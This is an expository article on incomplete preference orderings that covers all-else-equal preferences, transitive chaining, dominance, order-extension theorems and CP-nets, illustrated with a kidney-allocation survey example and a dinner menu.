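# Incomplete preference orderings: combining partial preference statements through transitivity

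## Preference orderings and statements about single attributes

A preference ordering records which of two options a person likes better, or that the person likes them equally well. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use such orderings to describe what someone wants and to work out what that person should choose. They usually assume that the ordering covers every pair of options, but what people actually say seldom does. Someone looking for a flat can say that a lower rent is better and that a shorter commute is better, and still have no view on whether a cheap flat an hour from work is better than an expensive one nearby. Researchers who work on incomplete preference orderings study how much follows from statements like these and what to do about the pairs they leave unranked.

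### The basic relations

Most formal work starts from one relation, weak preference, written x ≽ y and read "x is at least as good as y". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses it to define strict preference and indifference. A person strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, when x is at least as good as y and y is not at least as good as x. The person is indifferent between them, written x ∼ y, when each is at least as good as the other. "Good" means good in that person's judgment, and the relation is purely comparative, so someone can prefer x to y and still think both are bad.

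An ordering is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z. It is complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An ordering can be transitive but incomplete, because transitivity does not require every pair of options to be compared.

Suppose a woman is considering three flats, A, B and C. She prefers A to B and has not ranked C against either. Weak preference then holds only from A to B and, trivially, from each flat to itself. This ordering is transitive, because a violation would require two linked comparisons without the third that they imply, and she has compared only one pair of different flats. But it is incomplete, because it does not rank A against C or B against C.

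Entering the two missing pairs as ties would be a mistake because indifference, unlike a missing comparison, has implications for other pairs. If she were indifferent between B and C, her preference for A over B would commit her, by transitivity, to preferring A to C, which she has not done.

In logic, a preorder is a transitive relation in which everything is at least as good as itself, and a total preorder is one that is also complete. The term "complete ordering" suits preferences better in the wider sense that allows ties, though some authors reserve it for orderings without them. A person does not always need a complete ordering to choose. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone choosing among five objects knows that she likes the first best, so she can take it without ranking the other four.

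### Why people state preferences one attribute at a time

Most options worth deliberating about have several features. An attribute is one such feature together with its possible values, such as a rent that is either high or low. An outcome is a description that gives every attribute a value. With n two-valued attributes there are 2ⁿ outcomes. Three attributes give 8 outcomes and 28 pairs to compare, ten give 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs, and twenty give over a million outcomes and some 550 billion pairs. Transitivity makes many of these comparisons unnecessary, but even an efficient sorting procedure could need almost 9,000 of them to rank 1,024 outcomes.

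Because of this growth, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, judged it usually infeasible to ask people for a full ranking directly. They added that users often lack the patience, and sometimes the ability, to give detailed rankings. But almost anyone can supply ten statements of the form "low rent is better than high rent", one for each attribute, in a minute.

### The all-else-equal reading

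A statement about a single attribute needs interpreting before anyone can draw conclusions from it, because nobody can choose an attribute such as low rent by itself. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson opened *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996) with a conversation that he used again in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences* (2001). He had told his wife that a round table would be better for their living room than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square table that does not differ significantly from it in height, wood, finish, price and the like, not that any round table is better than any square one. Such preferences are called *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal", and Hansson thought that most of the preferences people express or act on are of this type.

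Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, made precise why the reading he rejected fails. Let "high pay is better than low pay" mean that every well-paid job is at least as good as every badly paid one, and let "short hours are better than long hours" mean the same for hours. Suppose one job has high pay and long hours, and another has low pay and short hours. The pay statement implies that the first job is at least as good as the second, and the hours statement implies the reverse. The person therefore counts as indifferent between the two, although she has never considered the question, and she cannot later add without contradiction that she prefers the better-paid job. Doyle and Wellman proved that, however many statements of this kind a person makes, they distinguish only three grades of outcome. Outcomes with every favoured feature are at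 the top, those with none are at the bottom, and all the others are tied in between.

The statement ranks far fewer pairs of outcomes on the all-else-equal reading. Preferring value a₁ of an attribute to value a₂, all else equal, means preferring any outcome with a₁ to the otherwise identical outcome with a₂. With ten two-valued attributes, one such statement still ranks 512 pairs. It doesn't rank pairs that also differ on another attribute, so the two jobs above stay unranked until the person says more.

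Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2008), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, distinguish "all else being equal" from "all else being normal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) gives the example of a man who prefers red wine to white, but not if the red is poisoned and the white is not. Under the "normal" reading, poison is an abnormal circumstance that defeats the preference statement. Under the "equal" reading, the statement does not apply because the glasses differ in a second attribute, but this works only if poison is on the list of attributes. If it is not, the glasses match in everything except colour, and the statement ranks the poisoned red above the white. The all-else-equal reading is therefore exact only relative to a chosen list of attributes.

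It also presupposes something about the person. A blanket statement that low rent is better than high rent is true of her only if her preference never changes direction as the other attributes vary. Decision analysts call this condition preferential independence. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, defines it for any set of attributes: the set is preferentially independent of the rest if the person's ordering of outcomes that differ only within the set does not depend on the levels at which the rest stay fixed. In symbols, let x₁ and x₂ be any two ways of filling in the set, and y₁ and y₂ any two ways of filling in the rest. Then

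x₁y₁ ≽ x₂y₁ if and only if x₁y₂ ≽ x₂y₂.

Boutilier and colleagues take this formula from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook, which had circulated in manuscript as Raiffa and Keeney (1975), *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*. The economist W. M. Gorman studied the same condition in 1968 and called it separability.

Preferential independence can fail in ordinary cases. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, describe someone who prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain and prefers not to wear one otherwise. No unconditional statement of preference about raincoats is true of this person. Where independence holds, it fixes the direction of a preference but not its strength. A letting agent who knows that a client likes low rents and short commutes, each independently of the other, still doesn't know how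 much extra rent she would pay to save twenty minutes.

### How the idea developed

Philosophers trace the study of preference structure back to the third book of Aristotle's *Topics*. The modern logic of preference begins with Sören Halldén's *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957), which offers two formal systems. In both, "better" is transitive, and nothing can be both better and worse than the same thing. Completeness is an axiom of the second system but only one of fourteen optional additions to the first, so Halldén's book already allowed incomplete orderings.

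Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963) turned the all-else-equal reading into a rule, now known as amplification. Let p and q be the states being compared, and r any state of affairs not mentioned in the comparison. Then p is better than q exactly when p with r is better than q with r, and p without r is better than q without r. Applying the rule to every such r holds the rest of the world constant. Computer scientists revived this reading in the 1990s, as van Benthem and colleagues recount.

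In economics, the standard theory of choice under risk, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes that a person can compare any two alternatives. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a parallel theory that drops this assumption and so allows incomplete orderings. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, inaccurate about real people and hard to accept even as an ideal. One of his theorems was false as stated, and Aumann (1964), in a correction under the same title, supplied extra conditions under which it holds.

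Work on preferences in artificial intelligence started from goals. Planning programs of the time searched for a sequence of actions that would make some condition true, such as a hungry monkey having bananas. Such a goal divides outcomes into successes and failures, but it doesn't help in choosing between plans that all succeed or all fail. In *A Logic of Relative Desire*, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) set out to formalize desires, as had already been done for beliefs. In a companion paper, Wellman and Doyle proposed that to have a goal is to prefer, all else equal, that the condition be true. Several goals together then produce a partial ordering. One outcome is at least as good as another if it achieves every goal the other achieves and matches it in everything the goals do not cover. The ordering does not rank two outcomes when each achieves a goal that the other does not.

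Wellman and Doyle assume that the agent has a complete ordering and treat the goals as a partial description of it. Doyle and Wellman likewise regard the full ordering as an ideal that no one can hope to write down, because there are too many outcomes, or even infinitely many. In Aumann's theory, by contrast, the preferences themselves may have gaps, which may remain however many questions the agent answers.

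### An example: ranking patients for a kidney

Some kidney patients have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, these patients trade donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of trades that produces the most transplants. Sometimes several sets tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) wanted to break those ties by asking the public which patients should come first.

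To find suitable attributes, the researchers asked 100 people to name four that an allocation policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. The corresponding counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for health problems outside the patient's control. The next category, whether the patient has dependents, was named only 18 times as something to consider, and the researchers used just the top three. The lead for age is probably inflated, as they acknowledge, because the survey's instructions used age as an example. They then gave each attribute two values.

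| Attribute | Value the researchers expected respondents to favour | Other value |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 30 years old (Y, young) | 70 years old (O, old) |
| Drinking before diagnosis | 1 alcoholic drink per month (R, rare) | 5 alcoholic drinks per day (F, frequent) |
| Other health | No other major health problems (H, healthy) | Skin cancer in remission (C, cancer) |

Three attributes with two values each give eight patient profiles, each abbreviated to three letters. For example, YRH is a 30-year-old who rarely drank and is otherwise healthy, and OFC is a 70-year-old who drank heavily and has had skin cancer. The eight profiles form 28 pairs. Freedman and colleagues showed all 28 pairs to each of 289 new participants and asked which patient should get the kidney, which produced 8,092 choices. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) later gave the same 28 comparisons to a range of language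 models in *Who Gets the Kidney?*

The middle column of the table records what the researchers expected of their respondents. This report uses those expectations as an example and does not endorse them. Neither team was writing medical policy. Freedman and colleagues advise against applying their results to a real exchange, which would need input from doctors, patients and donors, and more than two values for an attribute such as age. Dickerson and colleagues call their scenarios diagnostic because they isolate value judgments from the medical and logistical constraints of real allocation.

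The example is small enough for a survey to ask about all 28 pairs, which is rare and makes it a useful test case. With five values per attribute, there would already be 125 profiles and 7,750 pairs. A respondent might instead see none of the pairs and make only three statements: all else equal, the kidney should go to the patient who is 30 rather than 70, to the one who drank rarely rather than frequently, and to the one who is healthy rather than in remission from skin cancer. The first statement ranks YRH above ORH, since those two patients differ only in age. None of the three statements ranks YFH, a young heavy drinker, against ORH, an old light drinker. Such a comparison may be open because nobody has asked the respondent about it, or because the respondent has thought about it and has no answer.

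## Chaining statements about independent attributes

Chaining is simplest when each attribute is preferentially independent of the others, meaning that its preferred value is the same whatever values the others take. Suppose this is true for the respondent who makes the three kidney statements. Each statement compares only patients who differ in one attribute, but chaining the three orders 19 of the 28 pairs of patients.

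### From single changes to chains

The procedure starts by comparing every pair of outcomes that differ in only one attribute, and records the outcome with the preferred value of that attribute as better. Boutilier and colleagues call a change from the preferred value of one attribute to the other value, with the other attributes fixed, a worsening flip, and its reverse an improving flip. The eight patient profiles allow 12 worsening flips, four for each statement, because the two fixed attributes have four combinations of values.

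| Statement | Pairs it ranks directly |
|---|---|
| 30 rather than 70 | YRH ≻ ORH, YRC ≻ ORC, YFH ≻ OFH, YFC ≻ OFC |
| Rare rather than frequent drinking | YRH ≻ YFH, YRC ≻ YFC, ORH ≻ OFH, ORC ≻ OFC |
| Healthy rather than cancer in remission | YRH ≻ YRC, YFH ≻ YFC, ORH ≻ ORC, OFH ≻ OFC |

Transitivity then extends the list. YRH is better than ORH because of age, and ORH is better than OFH because of drinking, so YRH is better than OFH, although no single statement covers that pair. A sequence like this, in which each step follows from a stated preference, is a chain. Whenever the list contains x ≻ y and y ≻ z, we add x ≻ z, until nothing is left to add. The result is the transitive closure of the original list, the smallest transitive relation that contains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes this relation as ≻*, where A ≻* C means that either A ≻ C or a finite series of preferences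 leads from A to C through other options.

In the kidney example, the closure adds seven comparisons.

| New comparison | A chain that gives it |
|---|---|
| YRH ≻ YFC | YRH ≻ YFH ≻ YFC |
| YRH ≻ ORC | YRH ≻ ORH ≻ ORC |
| YRH ≻ OFH | YRH ≻ ORH ≻ OFH |
| YRC ≻ OFC | YRC ≻ ORC ≻ OFC |
| YFH ≻ OFC | YFH ≻ YFC ≻ OFC |
| ORH ≻ OFC | ORH ≻ ORC ≻ OFC |
| YRH ≻ OFC | YRH ≻ ORH ≻ ORC ≻ OFC |

Each of these pairs has more than one chain, because the changes can come in any order. For example, six chains lead from YRH to OFC.

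The remaining nine comparisons are open, meaning that the statements do not order the two patients in either direction.

| Open pair | First patient is better on | Second patient is better on |
|---|---|---|
| YFH and ORH | age | drinking |
| YFC and ORC | age | drinking |
| YRC and ORH | age | health |
| YFC and OFH | age | health |
| YRC and YFH | drinking | health |
| ORC and OFH | drinking | health |
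| YRC and OFH | age, drinking | health |
| YFH and ORC | age, health | drinking |
| ORH and YFC | drinking, health | age |

### Dominance

No chain connects the patients in any of the nine pairs, because each patient has an advantage that the other lacks. For example, worsening flips lead from YFH to YFC, OFH and OFC, but not to ORH, and from ORH to ORC, OFH and OFC, but not to YFH. Getting from YFH to ORH would take one change for the worse, in age, and one for the better, in drinking, but every step in a chain has to go in the same direction.

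One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. When the attributes are independent, chaining places one outcome above another exactly when the first dominates the second. If x dominates y, changing the attributes on which they differ from x's values to y's, one at a time, gives a chain of worsening flips from x to y. Conversely, worsening flips never improve an attribute, so the first outcome in a chain is at least as good as the last on every attribute and better on each one that changed.

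So in this case we can tell whether the statements rank two patients without searching for chains. We go through the attributes once and check whether all the differences favour the same patient.

### How quickly the open pairs take over

Dominance also makes the comparisons easy to count for any number n of two-valued attributes. Each statement ranks 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs directly, one for every way of filling in the other attributes, so n statements rank n·2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs. For the total after chaining, count the ways in which x can be at least as good as y on every attribute. On each attribute there are three possibilities: both have the preferred value, both have the other value, or only x has the preferred one. That makes 3ⁿ ordered pairs, of which 2ⁿ compare an outcome with itself. Chaining therefore settles 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ of the 2ⁿ⁻¹(2ⁿ − 1) pairs of different outcomes, a share of

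(3ⁿ − 2ⁿ) / (2ⁿ⁻¹(2ⁿ − 1)) ≈ 2·(3/4)ⁿ.

The approximation is poor for two or three attributes and good from about ten.

| Attributes | Pairs of outcomes | Ranked directly | Settled after chaining | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 83% |
| 3 | 28 | 12 | 19 | 68% |
| 5 | 496 | 80 | 211 | 43% |
| 10 | 523,776 | 5,120 | 58,025 | 11% |
| 20 | 549,755,289,600 | 10,485,760 | 3,485,735,825 | 0.6% |

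With twenty attributes, chaining twenty short statements yields almost 3.5 billion comparisons, over 300 times as many as the statements give directly, but still leaves more than 99% of the pairs undecided. Two outcomes picked at random differ on about half the attributes, and chaining can rank them only if all of those differences favour the same outcome. Finer distinctions within an attribute also reduce the share of pairs that chaining settles. If each of the three kidney attributes had five values, in a known order from best to worst, chaining would settle 3,250 of the 7,750 pairs, or 42% instead of 68%.

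Even the high shares at the top of the table are less useful than they look. With two attributes, the only unordered pair is the one where each outcome has a single preferred value. But as Boutilier and colleagues point out, a person must choose between those two outcomes when the outcome with both preferred values is impossible, and her two statements do not help her choose.

### Why chaining misses nothing

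Proving that chaining finds every comparison that follows from the statements requires a definition of "follows" that does not mention chains. A completion is a complete, transitive ordering that keeps every stated preference. It represents one full set of preferences the person could have, given what she has said. The statements entail a comparison if it holds in every completion.

Any comparison supported by a chain passes this test, because each completion contains every step of the chain and is transitive. It is harder to show that a pair without a chain fails, which means finding two completions that rank the pair in opposite orders.

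A strict partial order is a transitive relation in which no outcome is both better and worse than another. Edward Szpilrajn proved in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel* (1930) that every such order can be extended to rank all the pairs it left open while keeping all the comparisons it already had.

The proof extends the order to a complete ranking one unranked pair at a time. Suppose the order does not rank x against y, and we put x above y. Transitivity then requires that x and everything better than x go above y and everything worse than y. This could cause a contradiction only if the original order already ranked y above x, and by assumption it did not. So the enlarged relation is still a partial order, with at least one fewer unranked pair. With finitely many outcomes, repeating this step produces a complete ranking. Infinite sets need a form of the axiom of choice. *Order Extension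 and Szpilrajn's Extension Theorem* (Zeller and Stevens, 2019) gives a computer-checked proof of a more general version.

Nothing in the argument favours x over y, so there is also an extension that ranks y above x. Dushnik and Miller (1941) concluded in *Partially Ordered Sets* that every partial order is the intersection of complete rankings, meaning that some collection of complete rankings agrees on exactly the comparisons the order contains. In 1998, Donaldson and Weymark proved the corresponding result for orderings with ties, and *Intersection quasi-orderings* derives it from the version without ties. Applied to the transitive closure, the intersection result means that chaining finds exactly the entailed comparisons. Boutilier and colleagues proved the same for acyclic CP-nets, which also record preferences that depend on other attributes.

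In the kidney example, three complete rankings are enough to show that all nine pairs are open. Each ranking sorts the patients by one attribute first and uses the others to break ties.

| Order of priority | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Age, drinking, health | YRH, YRC, YFH, YFC, ORH, ORC, OFH, OFC |
| Drinking, health, age | YRH, ORH, YRC, ORC, YFH, OFH, YFC, OFC |
| Health, age, drinking | YRH, YFH, ORH, OFH, YRC, YFC, ORC, OFC |

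All three keep the 19 entailed comparisons. In an open pair, each patient is better than the other on at least one attribute, so their order depends on which of those attributes a ranking puts first.

Two rankings would not be enough. Showing that the statements do not entail that ORH is better than YFC requires a ranking in which youth outweighs rare drinking and good health combined. Two of the other pairs require a ranking in which rare drinking outweighs the other two attributes combined and one in which good health does. No single ranking can let two different attributes each outweigh the rest. Dushnik and Miller call the smallest number of rankings needed the dimension of the partial order, and one of their theorems implies that the dimension is n for n two-valued attributes.

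Knowing that the respondent scores patients by adding a fixed number of points for each preferred value would not settle any of the nine open pairs. Giving 4 points for the top-priority attribute, 2 for the next and 1 for the last produces each of the three rankings in the table. The pairs stay open until she reveals something about how many points each attribute gets. Aryal (2025) found a similar limit in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, which treats each preference as a favourable trade and allows trades to add up and cancel. The move from one outcome to another is a sum of favourable trades only if a chain of preferences already connects the two.

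### The 48 rankings that remain

Eight profiles have 8! = 40,320 possible rankings without ties, and only 48 of them keep all 19 comparisons. YRH must come first and OFC last. Two of the three patients with a single disadvantage must come second and third, in either order, which gives six possibilities. If the other patient with a single disadvantage comes fourth, the three with two disadvantages can follow in any of six orders. Otherwise, the patient with both of the disadvantages found in second and third place comes fourth, the other patient with a single disadvantage comes fifth, and the remaining two can follow in either order. The total is 6 × (6 + 2) = 48.

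The number of rankings consistent with the statements grows very fast as attributes are added. *Counterexamples to conjectures about Subset Takeaway and counting linear extensions* (Brouwer and Christensen, 2017) gives a count of 1,680,384 for four attributes and about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ for five. Brouwer and Christensen were the first to compute the count for seven, roughly 6.3 × 10¹³⁷. The top outcome in a ranking must be one that no other outcome beats, so for each such outcome they count the rankings of the remaining outcomes, then add up the counts.

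The survey answers fit the three statements well. Freedman and colleagues sorted the profiles by how often respondents chose them, from 94.0% for YRH to 6.4% for OFC, and the order was YRH, YRC, YFH, ORH, YFC, ORC, OFH, OFC. This is one of the 48 rankings consistent with the statements, and a random ranking would have a 1 in 840 chance of being among them. But the order pools the choices of 289 people, so it does not show that any one of them agreed with all 19 comparisons.

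Counting rankings can also mislead, because nothing in the statements implies that the 48 logically possible rankings are equally likely. ORH is above YFC in 44 of them, but a respondent who puts age before everything else has one of the other four.

Trade-offs between attributes can vary even when each attribute is independent by itself. Only 12 of the 48 orderings could come from adding points for each attribute. In the other 36, the trade-off between two attributes depends on the third. For example, a respondent might rank the young heavy drinker above the old light drinker when both are healthy (YFH above ORH), but reverse them when both have had cancer (ORC above YFC). She still prefers youth, rare drinking and good health in every case, so her three statements all remain true.

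### When an intermediate outcome is unavailable

A chain can pass through outcomes that nobody could choose. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a patient with blood type A and a type B donor can trade with either of two patients who have type B and a type A donor, but only one of those two can get a kidney. Suppose one has profile YRH and the other OFH. The chain between them goes through ORH or YFH, and the exchange may have no patient with that profile.

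This does not invalidate the inference, because the respondent's statements cover hypothetical patients as well as real ones, and the conclusion compares two patients who are both waiting. Which patients are waiting limits whom she can choose but does not affect her preferences.

*Preference-based Constrained Optimization with CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2003) keeps preferences and constraints separate in the same way. On a website where customers configure a product, the manufacturer knows which parts fit together, and the customer knows what she likes but may not know which combinations exist. The paper's algorithm looks for feasible outcomes that no other feasible outcome beats, and the chains it relies on may include infeasible outcomes.

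Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2004), in *Constrained CP-nets*, took the opposite view and counted a chain only if every outcome in it is feasible. This makes it easy to check whether an outcome is optimal, since a program only has to try single flips. The restriction can also break a cycle. In their example, a traveller prefers British Airways business class to British Airways economy for the leg room, and British Airways economy to Singapore Airlines economy for the air miles. He also prefers Singapore economy to Singapore business to save money, and Singapore business to British Airways business for the service. If he cannot afford Singapore business, the cycle is broken and British Airways business is his best option.

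Neither advantage matters much when attributes are independent, because dominance is already easy to check and can never form a cycle. But the rule still has a clear drawback. If ORH and YFH were both infeasible, YRH would no longer beat OFH, and both would count as optimal. Prestwich and colleagues accept that an outcome that loses in the original ordering can become optimal under their definition.

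According to *A Constraint-Based Approach to Preference Elicitation and Decision Making*, detailed questions about infeasible outcomes can waste effort, which is another objection to considering them at all. This is a good reason not to ask about such outcomes one by one, but a general statement about an attribute covers them with no extra effort.

A chain is less trustworthy when it includes an intermediate outcome so odd that the person was probably not thinking of it when she stated her preference. Someone who prefers lower rents, all else equal, might suspect that something is wrong with a large central flat at a tenth of the usual rent. If a chain depends on such a flat, it is safer to ask her about that step directly, or to look for a chain that makes the changes in a different order.

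Sometimes changing the order does not help. Suppose a survey listed age and year of birth as separate attributes. "30 rather than 70, all else equal" would then compare a 30-year-old with a 70-year-old born in the same year. Two such patients could not exist at the same time, so the respondent has no real case to judge, and every chain from a young patient to an old one includes an impossible person. Treating age and year of birth as a single attribute avoids this problem.

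## Preferences that depend on other attributes

The person who wants a raincoat only when it rains can still express her preference in two statements: wearing one is better when it rains, and not wearing one is better when it is dry. Boutilier and colleagues designed CP-nets (conditional preference networks) to record statements like these. Chaining works on them as it does on unconditional statements, and it often ranks more pairs, because a conditional statement can make one attribute matter more than another, whether or not the speaker meant it to.

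### Parents and tables

For each attribute in a CP-net, a person first lists the other attributes that could change her preference among its values. These are the attribute's parents, and an arrow runs from each parent to the attribute. She then ranks the attribute's values once for every combination of its parents' values, and each ranking is a row in the attribute's table. In one example from Boutilier and colleagues, someone always prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. She wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they don't. The jacket and trousers have no parents, so each has a one-row table. The shirt's table has four rows, one for each combination of jacket and trousers. A CP-net for ten two-valued attributes with at most two parents each needs at most 40 rows, although the attributes' values can combine into 1,024 outcomes.

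In naming the parents she also claims that nothing else matters to the direction of her preference. Let z be one way of filling in the parents, x₁ and x₂ two values of the attribute, and y₁ and y₂ any two ways of filling in everything else. Then

x₁y₁z ≽ x₂y₁z if and only if x₁y₂z ≽ x₂y₂z.

This is preferential independence with the parents held fixed, and its name is conditional preferential independence.

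The arrows represent dependence between preferences, not causation. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) compares the two kinds of graph. In most graphical models of preference, fixing an attribute's parents makes its value independent of the other attributes. For causal graphs, the paper instead gets this independence by fixing the attribute's children, which are its direct effects.

The simplest example from Boutilier and colleagues has two attributes, soup and wine.

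| Attribute | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | always | fish ≻ vegetable |
| Wine | with fish soup | white ≻ red |
| Wine | with vegetable soup | red ≻ white |

Each row holds all else equal, so it compares dinners that differ in one attribute. The soup row gives two comparisons, one for each wine, and the wine rows give one each. Drawing the dinners as points, with an arrow for each of these comparisons, produces the induced preference graph. A chain is a path through it, and here a single path visits every dinner:

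fish soup with white wine ≻ fish soup with red ≻ vegetable soup with red ≻ vegetable soup with white.

The three rows therefore rank all six pairs of dinners. Two independent attributes also give four direct comparisons, but they leave one pair unranked because the two middle outcomes lie on separate routes from the best outcome to the worst. Reversing one of the wine comparisons puts all four dinners on a single route.

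### What a net entails

A completion of a CP-net is a complete ordering that agrees with every row of the net's tables. As before, the net entails every preference that holds in all of its completions. The soup-and-wine net has only one completion.

A net whose arrows form no cycle always has at least one ordering that satisfies it. We can construct one by choosing an attribute without parents and ranking all outcomes with its best value above all outcomes with its second-best value, and so on. We then remove that attribute and repeat the procedure within each group, using the preference-table rows that apply there.

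Boutilier and colleagues extend the dinner with a main course. The diner always prefers meat to fish. She prefers fish soup if the main course is meat, but vegetable soup if it is fish, because she doesn't want two fish courses. The wine still depends only on the soup. The arrows now run from main course to soup to wine, and the net orders the eight dinners almost completely.

| Place | Main course | Soup | Wine | Preferences it violates |
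|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | meat | fish | white | none |
| 2 | meat | fish | red | wine |
| 3 | meat | vegetable | red | soup |
| 4 or 5 | meat | vegetable | white | soup, wine |
| 4 or 5 | fish | vegetable | red | main course |
| 6 | fish | vegetable | white | main course, wine |
| 7 | fish | fish | white | main course, soup |
| 8 | fish | fish | red | main course, soup, wine |

The net leaves only one of the 28 pairs open and has two completions. The example with three independent kidney attributes also starts from twelve direct comparisons, but it leaves nine pairs open and has 48 completions.

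### Why parents take priority

The last column of the table explains most of the order. Violating the soup preference is worse than violating the wine preference, and violating the preference for meat is worse than either. The diner never stated this ranking, but it follows from the all-else-equal reading of her preferences. In the two-attribute dinner, for example, fish soup with red wine violates her wine preference, and vegetable soup with red wine violates her soup preference. Both dinners have red wine, so the soup row applies directly, and she prefers the one with fish soup.

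The same thing happens whenever the preference over a two-valued child reverses with the value of its parent. The child value that is worse under the better parent value is then better under the worse parent value. The two outcomes that contain this child value differ only in the parent, so the preference in the parent's row determines which is better.

The net implies that she would choose fish soup even if red were the only wine available, but she may not have meant this. "I prefer fish soup" could easily mean that she prefers it when each soup comes with the wine that suits it. In that case, she prefers fish soup with white wine to vegetable soup with red, but nothing follows about fish soup with red wine. Whoever builds the net can ask her which soup she would choose if there were only red wine. If she would switch to vegetable soup, her soup and wine preferences depend on each other.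 The arrows then form a cycle, and some nets with cycles are inconsistent. Alternatively, she can treat soup and wine as one attribute with four values and rank the four combinations, which requires a larger table.

In the kidney example, the number of pairs that chaining settles depends on whether the preference about drinking reverses with age. Suppose a respondent always prefers youth and good health, and prefers the rare drinker among 30-year-olds. If she says nothing about drinking among 70-year-olds, chaining settles 16 of the 28 pairs. If she prefers the rare drinker there too, her statements are the original three, and chaining settles 19. If, oddly, she preferred the frequent drinker among 70-year-olds, it would settle 22. The last two cases involve the same number of direct comparisons, so the three extra pairs come only from the reversal, which gives age priority over drinking.

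This priority holds when one violation is compared with one other. In the open pair of the three-course menu, one dinner violates the soup and wine preferences, while the other violates only the preference for meat. The net does not determine whether violating the two lower-priority preferences is worse than violating the higher-priority one.

### Finding the best outcome

To find the best outcome in an acyclic net with complete tables, a procedure that Boutilier and colleagues call a forward sweep first gives each attribute without parents its best value. It then follows the arrows, giving each remaining attribute its best value for the values its parents already have. The sweep visits each attribute once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of attributes. On the three-course menu, it assigns meat, then fish soup, then white wine.

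The sweep also works when some values are fixed in advance. If the kitchen has run out of meat, the main course is fixed as fish, and the sweep gives vegetable soup and red wine, the best of the four remaining dinners. The sweep can start from any dinner that respects the fixed values and go through its attributes one at a time. Each step improves the dinner or leaves it unchanged, and the sweep always ends at the same dinner, so that dinner must be preferred to all the others.

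Researchers at Ben-Gurion University used the sweep to lay out documents. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a physician writes a medical record with six parts and specifies how each should appear, depending on the others. The physician prefers to hide the CT image and, when it is hidden, to show the X-ray with its regions marked. When a reader opens the upper right part of the CT image, the sweep treats that choice as a fixed value and switches the X-ray to its plain version.

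If a table has gaps, as when the diner has no view on wine with fish soup, the sweep has to branch and may end with several outcomes that no other outcome beats. Gimenez and Mengin show in *Conditionally Acyclic CO-Networks for Efficient Preferential Optimization* that the best outcome is still quick to find in a class of cyclic nets they call conditionally acyclic.

### Whether one outcome can, or must, rank above another

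A kidney exchange has to choose among the patients who are waiting, and a shop among the products it stocks. Such a list can seldom be described by fixing the values of a few attributes, so the forward sweep is not enough, and the outcomes on the list have to be compared. Boutilier and colleagues distinguish two queries for this. An ordering query is true if x ranks above y in at least one completion, and a dominance query is true if x ranks above y in every completion. When the attributes are independent, this sense of dominance agrees with the attribute-by-attribute one.

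For an acyclic net with complete tables, ordering queries have a quick partial test. The test lists the attributes with parents before children and finds the first one on which outcomes x and y differ. The outcomes agree on that attribute's parents, so one row of its table determines which has the better value. That outcome can rank above the other, because the construction described earlier can produce a completion with that order.

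For any two outcomes, the test always shows that one order is possible, but it can miss that the reverse is possible too. For the open pair on the menu, it shows that meat with vegetable soup and white wine can rank above fish with vegetable soup and red wine, but not that the reverse is also possible. The test can still sort a whole list of products without contradicting anything the customer said, but the sorted list may not be her own ranking. Where her statements leave a pair open, the test tends to favour the outcome that does better on an attribute high in the graph, so a shop that sorted its stock this way would be filling gaps in her preferences with its own rule.

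Dominance queries need a search for a chain, and with conditional preferences the chain may have to leave an attribute's value and come back to it. Compare meat, fish soup and red wine, in second place, with fish, fish soup and white wine, in seventh. Both include the fish soup, but no chain between them keeps it throughout. Going upwards from the worse dinner, the chain is:

1. Change the fish soup to vegetable, which goes better with a fish main course.
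2. Change the white wine to red, which goes better with vegetable soup.
3. Change the fish main course to meat.
4. Change the vegetable soup back to fish, which goes better with meat.

The two dinners differ in two attributes, but the shortest chain takes four steps, so checking once which outcome is better on each attribute is no longer enough.

When each attribute has two values and at most one parent, a program can find such chains without undoing a choice. It starts from the worse outcome and sets aside any attribute at the bottom of the graph that already has the value it takes in the better outcome. It then improves the lowest attribute it can, and repeats. For the two dinners above, this procedure produces the four steps listed. Boutilier and colleagues proved that the number of steps grows at most with the square of the number of attributes, and that some pairs need that many.

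Other shapes of graph are harder.

| Graph, with two-valued attributes | Difficulty of a dominance query |
|---|---|
| Each attribute has at most one parent | quadratic time |
| No loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows | polynomial time, if the number of parents is bounded |
| At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
| Any acyclic graph | NP-hard |
| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

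Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the net. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, although a proposed solution, here a chain, is quick to check. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as an NP-complete one. For acyclic graphs in general, a chain can be so long that writing it down takes exponential time, and Boutilier and colleagues left open whether the problem is still in NP.

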